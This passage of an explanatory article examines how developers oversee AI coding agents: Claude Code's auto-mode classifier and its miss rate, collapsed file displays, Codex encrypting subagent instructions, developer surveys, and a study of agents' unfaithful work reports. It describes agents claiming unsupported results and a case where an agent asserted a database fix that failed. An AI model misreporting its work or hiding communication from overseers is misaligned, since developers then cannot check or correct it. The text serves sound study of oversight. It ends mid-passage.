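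Anthropic's February 2026 study of how much independence people give Claude Code looked at how supervision changes with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users run about 20% of their sessions with full auto-approval. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal collection of notes, the share passes 40% for users with 750 or more sessions, and the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* also reports that experienced users interrupt more, while The Decoder writes that they don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the rate, which almost doubles but stays low.

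Experienced users therefore seem to supervise less through prompts and more by watching the run and stopping it, which an approval rate doesn't measure. This way of supervising also makes the display more important, because developers can interrupt an agent only over something they see on the screen.

### The record that auto-approval leaves

Claude Code's session log contains the tool call and its result whether a person, a rule or the classifier allowed the call. The reason for allowing it is harder to find, since even the export's "config" label covers several reasons.

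Auto mode allows calls to a fixed list of safe tools that only read or search, and the user can extend this list with rules. It also allows edits inside the project, because the developer can review them later with Git. All other calls go to the classifier. In the date example, these would be only the installation, the two test runs and the deletion.

The classifier first gives a yes or no without any reasoning, and reconsiders a command step by step only if this quick check flags it. Anthropic built it this way to save time and money. As a result, the classifier produces no explanation for most of the commands it allows, so a log can't show why they seemed safe.

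A blocked call leaves a fuller record, because the refusal and its reason go into the conversation and so should be in the session log. The developer gets a notification and can find the call in a list under `/permissions`. Claude Almanac's *Auto mode*, a third-party copy of the documentation from April 2026, calls the list "Recently denied" and says that pressing `r` retries a call with manual approval.

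By October the list was called "Recently blocked", and on 30 October 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that developers can't approve a blocked call unless they can read it in full, even if the only obstacle is a short terminal window. This is sensible, because the classifier has already judged these calls risky, and the dangerous part of a long command may be at the end. The restriction ensures that developers can see the whole call, but a command such as `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do.

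In auto mode, the classifier could either allow or block call 8. By default, it allows packages that the project already lists as requirements, but `freezegun` isn't one of them. If the classifier blocked the installation, the log would contain the refusal, the reason and whatever the agent tried next, perhaps a test that doesn't need the package. If the classifier allowed it, the log would contain only an ordinary successful installation, with nothing to mark it as a close decision.

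The classifier lets some dangerous calls through. In Anthropic's tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. A command that ran in auto mode was probably harmless, since most commands are, but the classifier's approval doesn't prove it.

A refusal in the log may not be a person's decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer, and if no one is there to ask, the run ends. Since 6 November 2026, the `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting` setting has made Claude Code refuse any call that would otherwise wait at a prompt and continue working. Someone reading such a log months later could easily think the developer had refused the call.

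Developers who want a person to decide about certain commands can keep auto mode and add an "ask" rule for them. Claude Code applies these rules before the classifier and always shows a prompt, so Anthropic describes them as a human checkpoint. A rule for `pip install`, the usual command for adding a Python package, would probably have stopped the date run once, at call 8. If the company had turned on the export, the log would then contain a person's answer to that prompt instead of the label "config".

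## Two changes that hid detail, in Claude Code and Codex

Supervising an agent without approval prompts became harder in 2026, when Anthropic removed file names from Claude Code's default display and OpenAI removed some readable text from Codex's session log. Developers publicly complained about both changes.

### "Read 3 files"

Before version 2.1.20, Claude Code printed the name of each file it read and the pattern of each search. Calls 2 to 5 of the date example would have looked something like this:

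```
Read dates.py
Read importer.py
Read test_dates.py
Search "day_first"
```

From version 2.1.20, the same four calls looked more like this:

```
Read 3 files (ctrl+o to expand)
Searched for 1 pattern (ctrl+o to expand)
```

Suppose the company's project also has a payroll module with its own `dates.py`, and the agent opens that file by mistake. The old display would show the developer `payroll/dates.py` within seconds, but the new one shows "Read 3 files" whether or not they were the right files.

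*Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down*, a Hacker News discussion that WXLCKNO posted on 11 February 2026, drew 567 points and 393 comments. It concerned a critical article by a developer whom Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, addressed as Yoshi. One user asked Cherny what anyone was supposed to do with the number of files, and whether it could ever show that the model was on the right track. Nobody offered a use for the number in the part of the discussion that followed.

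### Why developers wanted the names

The most common reason was to stop the agent early. The user steinnes, replying to bcherny (Cherny's username), had often seen from the file names that Claude needed a little more context, and interrupted to supply it. This saved thousands of tokens and left more room for the rest of the conversation.

A chief technology officer said that in a large project, files containing the word "payment" or "onboarding" can belong to different parts of the business, and that he sees an agent pick the wrong part at least once a day. He wants to see the file names in the first three seconds so he can check that Claude is looking in the right place, then move on to another task, often a second Claude session. He said he didn't want a detailed view, because he doesn't plan to watch the rest of the run.

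Other developers wanted to check what the agent had access to. A commenter replying to beardyw (2026), in *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, wanted to notice when Claude misunderstood a request and started reading the whole codebase, or was about to change files that the developer didn't want touched. The collapsed lines covered reading and searching, and developers can still review edits as diffs, so the argument is stronger for reads than for changes. Claude Code reads files without asking even in manual mode, so for many developers the display was the only thing that would have shown them that the agent had opened a file containing passwords.

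Some users also missed the model's reasoning text. One had often seen Claude write that it needed to check several things to understand a problem and then not check them. When the reasoning was visible, this user could interrupt and send Claude back to check them.

Anthropic had probably thought least about the objection from a blind or low-vision developer, the technology chief of an accessibility company, who uses a screen reader (a program that speaks the text on the screen). Sighted developers can skim long output, but a screen reader user hears every line in order. The collapsed line hides the file names, and the detailed view reads out file contents and reasoning as well. The old display was a usable middle ground between the two. The developer asked for a single on/off setting that would show only file paths and search patterns.

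### Cherny's reasons

Cherny's main argument was that runs had become much longer. When Anthropic released Claude Code, he wrote, the model Sonnet 3.5 could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before it went wrong. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 often ran for minutes, hours or days. A display that suited a 30-second run would bury users in output from a longer one, and Cherny said users often complained about this. He wanted them to be able to pick out what mattered, such as file edits and particular tool calls, and open the rest when they needed it.

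He also pointed to the limits of terminals. They have little space and one font size, and Claude Code has to work even in those that show colours badly or draw text very slowly.

Anthropic's staff used the new display for more than a month before the release. Cherny wrote that "most users preferred" it but gave no figures. He also accepted that Anthropic had "missed the mark" for some users, and said the company shouldn't hide everything yet but might hide more as models improve.

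The argument about length is a good reason to put many reads on one line, but a much weaker reason to leave out the file names. *Show File in Collapsed Read* describes a third-party patch to Claude Code that prints "Read 3 files (src/foo.ts, src/bar.ts, src/baz.ts)". This display is as short as Anthropic's, and a developer who expected `importer.py` can see whether it is there. When the agent has read more than three files, the patch prints the last name and the number of others.

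### How verbose mode changed its meaning

Claude Code already had a "verbose mode", which showed reasoning text, output from hooks and full subagent output. After the first complaints, Anthropic kept the name and changed what the mode did. Cherny described the result as a setting with several states:

- In the default view, the developer sees counts of files and searches.
- In verbose mode, which the developer turns on under `/config` or with `--verbose`, the file names come back, without the reasoning text or hook output.
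- Ctrl+O opens the more detailed output.

When Cherny wrote this, verbose mode still included the full output of subagents. He promised to remove that in the next day's release.

The change to verbose mode gave most of the critics what they had asked for, but keeping the old name confused them. Users kept answering that they didn't want verbose mode, and Cherny kept explaining that it no longer meant what they thought. One commenter said they rename a button when its effect changes, so that users look for the new instructions. Tessl, a company that sells add-ons for coding agents, wrote about the dispute and still described verbose mode as a way to see the full record of a run. If a company in the business misread the change, ordinary users who had last tried verbose mode in 2025 had little reason to try it again.

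The user skywhopper, replying to Cherny, complained instead that developers who liked the old verbose mode had lost it. Ctrl+O only partly replaced it. One user who had worked in verbose mode reported that Ctrl+O showed only the last four messages in detail, and that they had to press Ctrl+E to see the rest. Cherny answered that it used to show all of them, but slow terminals stuttered when drawing that much text. Anthropic had recently rewritten the drawing code, and he planned to raise the limit to between 10 and 20 messages.

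Verbose mode may have become broader than Cherny described. According to Anthropic's changelog, Claude Code hides some hook messages by default and shows them with `--verbose` or in transcript mode. Each such addition makes verbose mode less useful to a screen reader user who wants only file paths.

Anthropic hasn't gone back to the old default. Claude Code still collapses reads into a count, and developers can see the file names in verbose mode, in transcript mode or, in fullscreen rendering, by clicking. *Show File in Collapsed Read* describes one concession, which shows the names while a call is running and hides them when the line collapses. Reading a file usually takes a fraction of a second, so this helps a developer who is already watching closely. The technology chief with the three-second check might catch the names, but if he looked away and back, he would find only the count.

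### Unreadable instructions in Codex

The Codex change affected the session log. When a Codex agent starts a subagent, it writes the subagent a task in ordinary language. The program on the developer's machine passes the task along and used to save a readable copy there.

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI merged a code change titled "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads". According to Vaughan (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*, the change reached users in version 0.138.0 on 8 June. Suppose that the agent fixing the date bug asks a subagent to look for other code that uses the same function. In simplified form, the log entry would once have contained this:

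```
content: "Find every caller of parse_date and list any
          that expect the month first."
```

After the change, it would contain something like this:

```
content: ""
encrypted_content: "<a long unreadable string>"
```

Only OpenAI's servers can decrypt the string. The subagent still receives and carries out its task, but the developer can't read the task, even though the file is on their disk.

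On 13 June, ignatremizov reported this in *Regression*, issue 28058 on Codex's GitHub page. Vaughan (2026), who runs a website about Codex, identifies him as Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat.

### What a developer can no longer find out

Suppose the subagent in the example reports that only `importer.py` calls `parse_date`, and a week later the company finds that an export script calls it too and now prints wrong dates. The two likely explanations are that the main agent asked only about the import code, or that it asked about every caller and the subagent stopped searching too soon.

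If the main agent narrowed the task, the developer should write a clearer request next time. If the subagent did poor work, a clearer request may not help, and the developer might choose a stronger model or check subagents' answers. The developer could find out which had happened by reading one line of the readable log, but with the encrypted log has to guess from the subagent's searches.

According to the person who brought the issue to Hacker News, Codex encrypts only the messages that delegate work between agents and leaves the rest of the session data readable. Vaughan adds that the log still records when each handover took place. The subagent's file reads and commands should therefore still be there, so a developer can answer the first three of the six questions about reconstructing a run. The developer cannot read the argument of the tool call that starts the subagent, and that argument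 determines most of the calls after it.

In a second Hacker News thread, one commenter called subagent instructions a strange place to draw a line, since the agent already acts freely on the developer's machine and nobody reads everything it does. Another replied that he does read the logs when something goes wrong, to work out which part of his own prompt wasn't explicit enough. A third pointed out that permissions concern what an agent may do now, while reading the instructions later is quality control, so a developer can reasonably give up permission prompts and still want the log. The critics of hiding the instructions have the better case, because a log is useful even if people read it only when they need it.

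One developer found that the change also stopped their tool for inspecting agent sessions from working in some cases. Third-party viewers can show what a display collapses, but they can't decrypt this text.

Vaughan also presents the change as a legal problem, because Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires automatic record-keeping. That article applies to AI systems the law classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or credit decisions. A tool for writing ordinary software usually isn't high-risk, so the debugging problem will affect far more developers than the legal one.

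### Which models, and for what reason

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, encryption is compulsory with Sol and Terra, the two larger versions of GPT-5.6, while the smallest version, Luna, still sends readable instructions. GPT-5.5 also required encryption for a while, but OpenAI has apparently moved it back to readable text. Several developers also reported that some handovers failed because the subagent couldn't decrypt its task, in some cases when both agents used the same model.

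OpenAI gave no reason. The Decoder found only confirmation of the change itself, and Vaughan reported no official reply on the issue as of 27 July 2026. Outsiders have offered two main explanations:

- OpenAI may want to stop distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the output of a stronger one. Instructions between agents would be good training material.
- OpenAI may want to protect privacy. Its programming interface already encrypts some intermediate data so that a later request can use it without OpenAI storing readable text on its servers.

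The Decoder considers both plausible. The privacy explanation accounts for encrypted delivery but not for the empty field on the developer's own disk, where a readable copy would reveal nothing to anyone else. The distillation explanation fits the empty field better. It also fits with Codex already encrypting the model's raw reasoning and, according to a commenter, its summaries of long conversations. This is still a guess about motive. Encryption isn't technically necessary, since OpenAI's programming reference allows messages between agents to be either plain text or encrypted.

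Remizov proposes that Codex keep the encrypted message for delivery and save a readable copy next to it for the developer. This would help distinguish the two explanations. The change would have almost no downside for OpenAI if it cares about privacy on its servers, but the copy would defeat the purpose if it wants to keep the text from competitors.

Developers who need the text have had to work around the change. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one way, which is to set `model = "gpt-5.6-luna"` and accept weaker reasoning. Another is to start several Codex sessions from the developer's own program, so that it passes the instructions along rather than Codex. That takes more work, but the instructions are readable because the developer's program sends them.

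There is no sign that OpenAI has reversed the change for the larger models. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists the releases from 27 October to 18 November 2026, and none restores readable instructions. OpenAI could have restored them between August and late October. A developer can check by starting a subagent and opening the log. The November notes mention a setting, `agents.enabled`, that turns subagents off.

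### The two changes compared

| | Claude Code, from 2.1.20 | Codex, from 0.138.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Names of files read, search patterns | The main agent's instructions to subagents |
| Before | Shown by default | Readable in the session log |
| After | Expandable | Encrypted in the session log |
| Ways to get it | Verbose mode, Ctrl+O, a log viewer | None afterwards; for new runs, Luna or separate sessions |
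| Vendor's explanation | Cherny's replies in February 2026 | None as of 27 July 2026 |
| Latest known state | Counts are still the default | No reversal in the notes for 27 October to 18 November 2026 |

A developer who learns of the Claude Code change a week late has lost very little, because the names stay in each run's log until Claude Code deletes it, and one key press shows them. The developer has only missed the chance to interrupt runs that went wrong. With the Codex change, nobody outside OpenAI can read the instructions from that week, and changing the settings affects only later runs.

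In November 2026, OpenAI also added a way to fold finished work in Codex's full-screen transcript, a change much closer to Anthropic's. Releasebot's notes for version 0.169.0 describe it as an option that the developer turns on, and the folded tool output stays searchable. Developers with long sessions can get the shorter display that Cherny wanted for them without changing the display for everyone else.

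### What complaints can and can't establish

Some of the critics' points hold however few critics there were. Anyone can run Claude Code and see "Read 3 files", or open a Codex log and find an empty field. One screen reader user is also enough to show that a collapsed line can shut somebody out, and one developer who habitually checks the first few file names that the names were useful.

The comments can't show what most users prefer. People who liked the shorter display, or never noticed it, had little reason to join a thread whose title says that the product is being dumbed down. A few commenters did favor hiding detail, including one who wanted to hide all the code that Claude writes and see only summaries, plans and questions. The 393 comments also include Cherny's own replies, praise for Claude Code and complaints about memory use, so the total overstates the number of objections.

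The number of complaints is also a poor guide to how much detail a change removed. The Codex change did more lasting damage to the record, but issue 28058 had only 27 interactions by 27 July, a small fraction of the number of comments on the Claude Code thread. Every Claude Code user saw the new lines on the first day, whereas the encrypted text appears only in the logs of Codex users who run subagents with certain models, and they find it only if they look for it.

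Cherny's claim that most users preferred the new display has a similar weakness. The month of testing he described took place inside Anthropic, among people who know the product unusually well and can ask a colleague how to find the hidden file names.

Anthropic could publish the share of users who turned on verbose mode after February, which would be better evidence than either. Even that number would be hard to interpret, because users who never learn that the setting exists would count as satisfied. The user dinp wrote of having felt like the only person bothered by the missing names, and asked Anthropic to show a short message for a few days explaining how to get them back.

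## What developers say they read and check

The developers who complained about Claude Code and Codex chose to complain, so their comments can't show how much of an agent's work most developers read. Researchers have studied this directly. Salerno and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports 17 earlier interviews that help explain the survey results. In all three studies, developers mostly describe checking what the agent produced, and they pay less attention to the steps it took.

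### Who answered

Salerno and colleagues recruited 18 interviewees, mainly through their professional networks, and interviewed them between June and August 2026. Nine worked in Sweden, and 13 worked for companies with more than 500 employees. The researchers then turned the interview answers into tick-box options for a survey that took eight to ten minutes. They shared it through industry contacts, LinkedIn, Reddit, Bluesky and Mastodon, and did not pay respondents. They dropped incomplete responses, people who failed an attention check, and people whose job or experience didn't fit, which left 115 responses.

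The questions about approval, oversight and logs have only 107 respondents, because the survey skipped to the end for the eight people who said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission. Developers who run agents without permission prompts could truthfully have given that answer, so the eight may include some of the people who supervise least.

Wu and colleagues ran a longer survey in August and September 2026 and offered US$6 for a valid response. They received 583 submissions, 492 through LinkedIn posts and referrals and 91 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Most of the submissions didn't survive screening:

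- 122 were incomplete, duplicated, failed an attention check or had a similar fault. Five of these identified themselves as bots or language models.
- 251 took less than 13 minutes, when people in the pilot had typically needed 24.
- Seven more looked suspicious when the researchers read them. One contained an open answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

The researchers excluded submissions completed in under 13 minutes because completion times formed two clusters, and a submission near that time was about equally likely to belong to either. All 251 of these fast submissions came from LinkedIn and referrals, where 124 of 492 remained at the end, compared with 79 of 91 on Prolific. The limit could still have removed some honest people who read fast and kept bots that took longer. The main results pointed the same way in both groups, which is somewhat reassuring.

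The 203 people who remained were mostly active users. Half used agents every day, 79% used Claude Code, and nearly two thirds lived in the United States.

### Reading the changes and reading the steps

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% of respondents said they review the agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% said they check its reasoning, its logs or the record of its steps. The second figure is hard to interpret because one answer covered all three. It could include both people who glance at the reasoning text as it scrolls past and people who open the session log and search it for a command.

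The table lists developers' stated habits next to the six questions they would need to answer to reconstruct a run. The questions about commands and their output share one row.

| Question about the run | Salerno and colleagues | Wu and colleagues (about 203) |
|---|---|---|
| Which files did the agent read? | 26.2% watch which files it reads (of 107) | 21% often approve reads of secret or sensitive files without close review |
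| Which commands ran, and what came back? | 67.0% check reasoning, logs or steps (of 115) | 20% log or audit the agent's actions |
| What changed in the code? | 73.9% review changes by hand (of 115) | 56% inspect diffs |
| Who or what approved each action? | 47.7% say they read permission requests carefully (of 107) | 63% require approval or warnings before risky actions |
| What changed outside the project? | No figure | No figure |

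Neither paper reports how many developers check afterwards for changes outside the project, such as an installed package or a deleted temporary file, though the interviews contain a few hints. For example, one person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said they had let an agent change one project in a workspace and found that it had changed others too.

Claude Code's replacement of file names with a count most affected the 26.2% of respondents who watch which files the agent reads. The survey came months later, so some respondents may have stopped watching because the names were no longer shown. More respondents, 45.8%, said they wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed.

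Developers' answers about approval prompts varied with the wording of the question. In one question that allowed several answers, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, 31.8% said they check the file named in the request, 25.2% said they look at the command or title, and 20.6% said they approve by default. In a later question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least 24 of the 107 respondents claimed close attention without saying they read requests carefully. Perhaps they look at the file name, decide it's harmless and skip the rest, which only some people would call close attention.

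Respondents agreed more about what makes them check a request more carefully. Of them, 76.6% said they take more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the real share is probably higher. These answers are consistent with the 93% approval rate that Anthropic reported.

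Of the respondents, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent during a run when necessary, and 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring. The percentages add up to more than 100%, so some people must have given both answers. They may leave routine runs alone and step in on others.

### Full understanding and frequent doubt

When Salerno and colleagues asked 115 people how well they understand what agents do, 73.0% claimed full understanding, 24.3% partial understanding and 0.9% none. In the same part of the survey, 62.6% said they doubt that agents are doing what they claim. At least 41 people, more than a third, must have both claimed full understanding and expressed this doubt.

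Both answers can be sincere, because "understanding" can mean different things. One interviewee said they understood the output and the "observable things" but not what happens underneath. Another respondent wrote that they understood the technical setup but still sometimes doubted whether the agent did what it claimed. In the date example, a developer can understand every line of the diff and still not trust the statement "The date tests pass", because they know the agent loop never checks it.

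Still, the 73.0% is probably too high. Almost half of the interviewees, who answered in their own words, described partial or no understanding. Salerno and colleagues also warn that people usually rate their understanding higher than a test would show.

Doubt may be the more useful of the two answers for supervision, because a developer who doubts a claim has a reason to open the log. One interviewee said they step in when the agent says it has done something but doesn't show the changes. Subagents make this rule hard to follow. Another interviewee said you can't really see what subagents are doing or which instructions they have, and encryption had by then made the instructions unreadable for Codex users with the larger models.

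### Careful code reviewers at the prompt

Wu and colleagues asked the same people how carefully they review code and how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. The types included running destructive commands, accessing the internet or outside services, changing production settings and reading secret files. Overall, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was highest for accessing the internet or outside services, at 36%, and lowest for reading secret files, at 21%.

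Of the 105 respondents who said they carefully review most or all generated code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 65 (67%) of the other 97. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = .383).

The groups could still differ. The odds of approving without close review could plausibly be anywhere from less than half to 1.4 times as high among careful code reviewers as among the others. But most of the careful code reviewers said they approve at least some actions without close review.

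Approving without close review can be reasonable, since a developer who has seen the same test command forty times has little reason to study it again. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about allow rules, which reduce the number of prompts a developer sees.

People who inspect diffs are a partial exception. They approved four of the seven types without close review less often than other respondents did:

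- reading secret or sensitive files
- accessing personal, customer or confidential data
- changing production, deployment or database settings
- running destructive or privileged commands

Wu and colleagues compared 76 combinations of review habit and action type and found six significant links after correcting for the number of tests. Four of the six involved diffs, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. The links are moderate in size. When a developer who inspects diffs is paired at random with one who doesn't, the non-inspector is more often the one who approves more freely. For the action type with the strongest link, the share of pairs in which the non-inspector approves more freely is 33 percentage points higher than the share in which the inspector does.

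Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check before they approve. This fits changes to settings files, because a prompt can show the old and new lines. It fits reading a password file or deleting a folder much less well, because the prompt doesn't normally include a diff for either. A better explanation may be that people who open the diff prefer the original record to the agent's summary, and bring the same habit to the prompt. The wording of the questions could also matter. People can be generous when judging whether they do something "carefully", but they either inspect diffs or they don't. That would explain why diff inspection predicted approval and general carefulness didn't.

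The exception is only partial because the other three types of action showed no such link, and the survey can't show that opening diffs causes the difference. Requiring everyone on a team to open diffs might not make their approvals more careful.

Developers who knew of the risks didn't report reading more closely either. Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The link remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might increase both the incidents they hear of and the prompts they click through. Developers who gave agents more independence also tended to approve more without close review, and they didn't report more safeguards.

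### Four forms of oversight, and the stand-ins for reading

The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. All three researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the 17 developers, because developers elsewhere were often reluctant to discuss their work with agents. Everyone used agents at least weekly. The researchers sorted what the developers described into four forms of oversight:

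- A priori control means setting limits before giving the agent a task. For the date bug, the developer could have written in the project's instruction file that the agent must not install packages.
- Co-planning means agreeing on an approach with the agent, often by splitting the work into small pieces.
- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stopping it when necessary.
- Post hoc review means checking the result afterwards.

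The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched agents in real time, and most never deliberately looked at the reasoning text. They talked most about reviewing the result. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, however, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents. Differences between the studies may explain this. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees gave agents small tasks, and on production software an agent usually finished in about a minute or less, which left little to interrupt. A year later, agents often ran for much longer. It is also easier to tick "I interrupt when necessary" in a survey than to describe the last interruption to an interviewer.

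Because interviewees couldn't read everything, they also described shortcuts for checking the result. Many treated the agent's plan as a faithful description of what it had done. One developer said he looks at the plan and doesn't care what the agent does in between. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed summaries and method names for anything odd, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the technology themselves. One developer ran the same prompt through two agents and felt more confident when they agreed.

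Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations, which seems fair for ordinary work. But in the date bug task, none of them would have led the developer to the installation in call 8 or the deletion in call 14, because they all concern the code. A plan would probably have mentioned changing `parse_date` and adding a test, and the agent did both. The tests passed, the summary was true, and a second agent would very likely have found the same fix.

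Developers vary in how closely they check an agent's work. One interviewee reads and approves every line in serious projects, because colleagues make decisions that depend on him knowing exactly how the code works. Another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings of how much independence they gave agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1%.

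### What people can't report about themselves

Developers who are asked "Do you check the agent's steps?" have to sum up months of varied behaviour in one answer. They may best remember the times they were careful, and most professionals would rather say they check than say they don't. Wu and colleagues tried to limit both problems by keeping the survey anonymous and asking about the past month, but no wording removes them.

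*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 19 experienced developers who shared their screens and thought aloud for about 40 minutes while using their own agents on their own projects. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervise. They insisted on separating "monitor" (reading the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes as they appeared) from "wait" (leaving the agent alone), which older models of supervision had treated as one activity. People moved back and forth between the two within one run. One participant described reading for a bit, doing something else, coming back, and stopping the agent if something seemed really off. Another said that while waiting he does other work or watches YouTube.

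The first of these people could truthfully tick nearly every box in Salerno and colleagues' survey, because they check the agent's steps, interrupt it when necessary and also let it run with little monitoring. Their answers wouldn't show which steps they read, and a command such as the one that deletes `/tmp/invoices.csv` is on the screen for only a moment. The people in Park and colleagues' study knew that researchers were watching, so they may have read more than they do when alone.

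Eye tracking comes closer to measuring reading. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Afterwards, 20 of the 32 said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The recordings showed that participants looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer for the more complex passages, but didn't scan it more thoroughly. The researchers see a gap between what reviewers intend and what they do.

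The gap is smaller than it sounds, since a person can apply the same criteria but take longer. The study covered finished code, so it can't show whether people read an agent's commands. But it does show that an interview can miss a change in reading that an instrument detects, even when the reviewer has no obvious motive to hide it.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) used screen recordings to study ten developers working with Copilot. Its limitations section states that an open window, a moving cursor or scrolling doesn't prove attention. Measured monitoring time may overstate how much people attend to the agent, because they can leave its panel open and look away. Measured time viewing code may understate how much they read, because they can read without touching anything.

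Volunteer samples have a different weakness. Nobody knows how the 115 and the 203 volunteers compare with developers in general. People who are interested in agents, or annoyed by them, are more likely to answer a survey about them, and Wu and colleagues' sample excludes people who have given up on agents. The 73.9% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of all developers who review an agent's changes by hand. Surveying more volunteers in the same way wouldn't help, because the same kinds of people would answer.

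Comparisons within one survey are more reliable. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, almost three times as many people said they review changes as said they watch which files the agent reads. More people may have falsely claimed to review changes than to watch file reads, because only reviewing is a professional duty, but the difference in false claims would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

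### Wanting logs and not reading them

Of the 107 respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% said they would like persistent information or audit logs, more than chose any other reported option. One interviewee wanted everything logged, including the commands, as an audit trail. Another imagined a picture of the file system showing where the agent had been and what it had seen. But 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip the reasoning text or stop reading it early because they are short of time, tired or overloaded with information.

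Salerno and colleagues don't report how many of the people who want logs also read less of the reasoning text. The two groups, 62 people (57.9%) and 45 people (42.1%), add up to exactly the total of 107, so they might not overlap at all, and everyone who wants logs could read the reasoning text diligently. That is unlikely, since the answers come from separate questions and tired people want logs too.

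For people in both groups, the two answers fit together quite well because reasoning text and an audit log serve different purposes. Developers would have to read reasoning text while the agent works, but they can ignore a log until something goes wrong. If a colleague's tests fail two weeks after the date fix with an error about a missing package, a developer who skipped all the reasoning can search the log for `freezegun` and find call 8 in a minute.

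The demand for logs also depends on how researchers ask. Wu and colleagues asked respondents two open questions: what would make them willing to give agents more independence, and what one thing they would fix or add. Among the 90 people who answered both, 28% mentioned being able to see what the agent does and why in reply to the first question, but only 14% did in reply to the second. In both cases most people wanted the agent to get the work right. So developers seem to want records mainly as a condition for trusting the agent with more. One respondent asked for "a persistent, reviewable action log" in that context. A tick-box list like Salerno and colleagues' probably draws more support for logs than an empty text field, because people can easily agree that logs would be nice to have.

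Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said that they log or audit agent actions, but 79% use Claude Code, which writes a session log by default. Some may not know that the log exists, and others may not count it because they did nothing to create it and never open it. The 20% is therefore a better estimate of how many developers deliberately keep or check records than of how many runs are logged. For some of those who asked for persistent logs, the problem may be that Claude Code deletes its session logs after 30 days.

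In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents, and 69% agreed that reading line by line can't keep up with the amount of code agents write. Half said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that products should make the important actions easier to find, and Wu and colleagues want a record of actions that is as easy to review as a diff. For the date bug, such a record could leave out the eight reads and searches, the two test runs, and the two edits, which the diff already shows. It would then have two lines, one for installing `freezegun` and one for deleting `/tmp/invoices.csv`, and a developer who skips reasoning text might well read both.

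## How agents' reports compare with their recorded actions

Researchers can check an agent's work report against the session log, which contains the calls and results the report describes. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports this way and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%).

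### Splitting a report into claims

A single work report can be partly true, so researchers split it into claims and check each one separately. The work report for the date bug contains three claims:

1. The agent fixed the swapped day and month.
2. The agent added a test.
3. The date tests pass.

The checker then looks in the log for calls and results that support each claim. Call 11 added the test, and call 13 returned "10 passed". Support for the first claim comes from the edit in call 10 and the test result together, and it covers only the date formats in the tests.

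The scope of a claim matters too. If the agent had written "All tests pass", the log would show a successful test run, but only of `test_dates.py`. Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what they support, so this one would probably count as unfaithful. A missing test alone doesn't make a claim unfaithful. If the log lacks the evidence to decide, the claim stays unresolved.

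### SWE-chat, the source of most real sessions

Several of the results below come from SWE-chat, a collection by Baumann and colleagues. Developers join by installing Entire.io, an open-source tool that saves each agent session on a separate branch of the project and links it to the resulting commits. The tool also records whether the agent or the developer wrote each committed line. As of September 2026, SWE-chat covered more than 700 public projects and contained 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

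The developers are early adopters who work in public, so the collection contains no private company code. Yang and colleagues point out that a session may leave no log if the developer abandoned its output, so the collection may contain too few failures.

SWE-chat also keeps growing, and studies have used different releases. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,785 of its sessions, and *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) uses 5,851. Many sessions must be in both. Yang and colleagues also used SWE-chat, so agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate samples.

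### The database that stayed empty

In one SWE-chat session, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls meant to create the tables at startup and wrote, "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them." The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

When the user objected, the agent reread the routine that its new calls used. The routine was discarding every piece of SQL (the language of database commands) that it should have run, because each piece began with a comment. An invented example shows how this can happen:

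```
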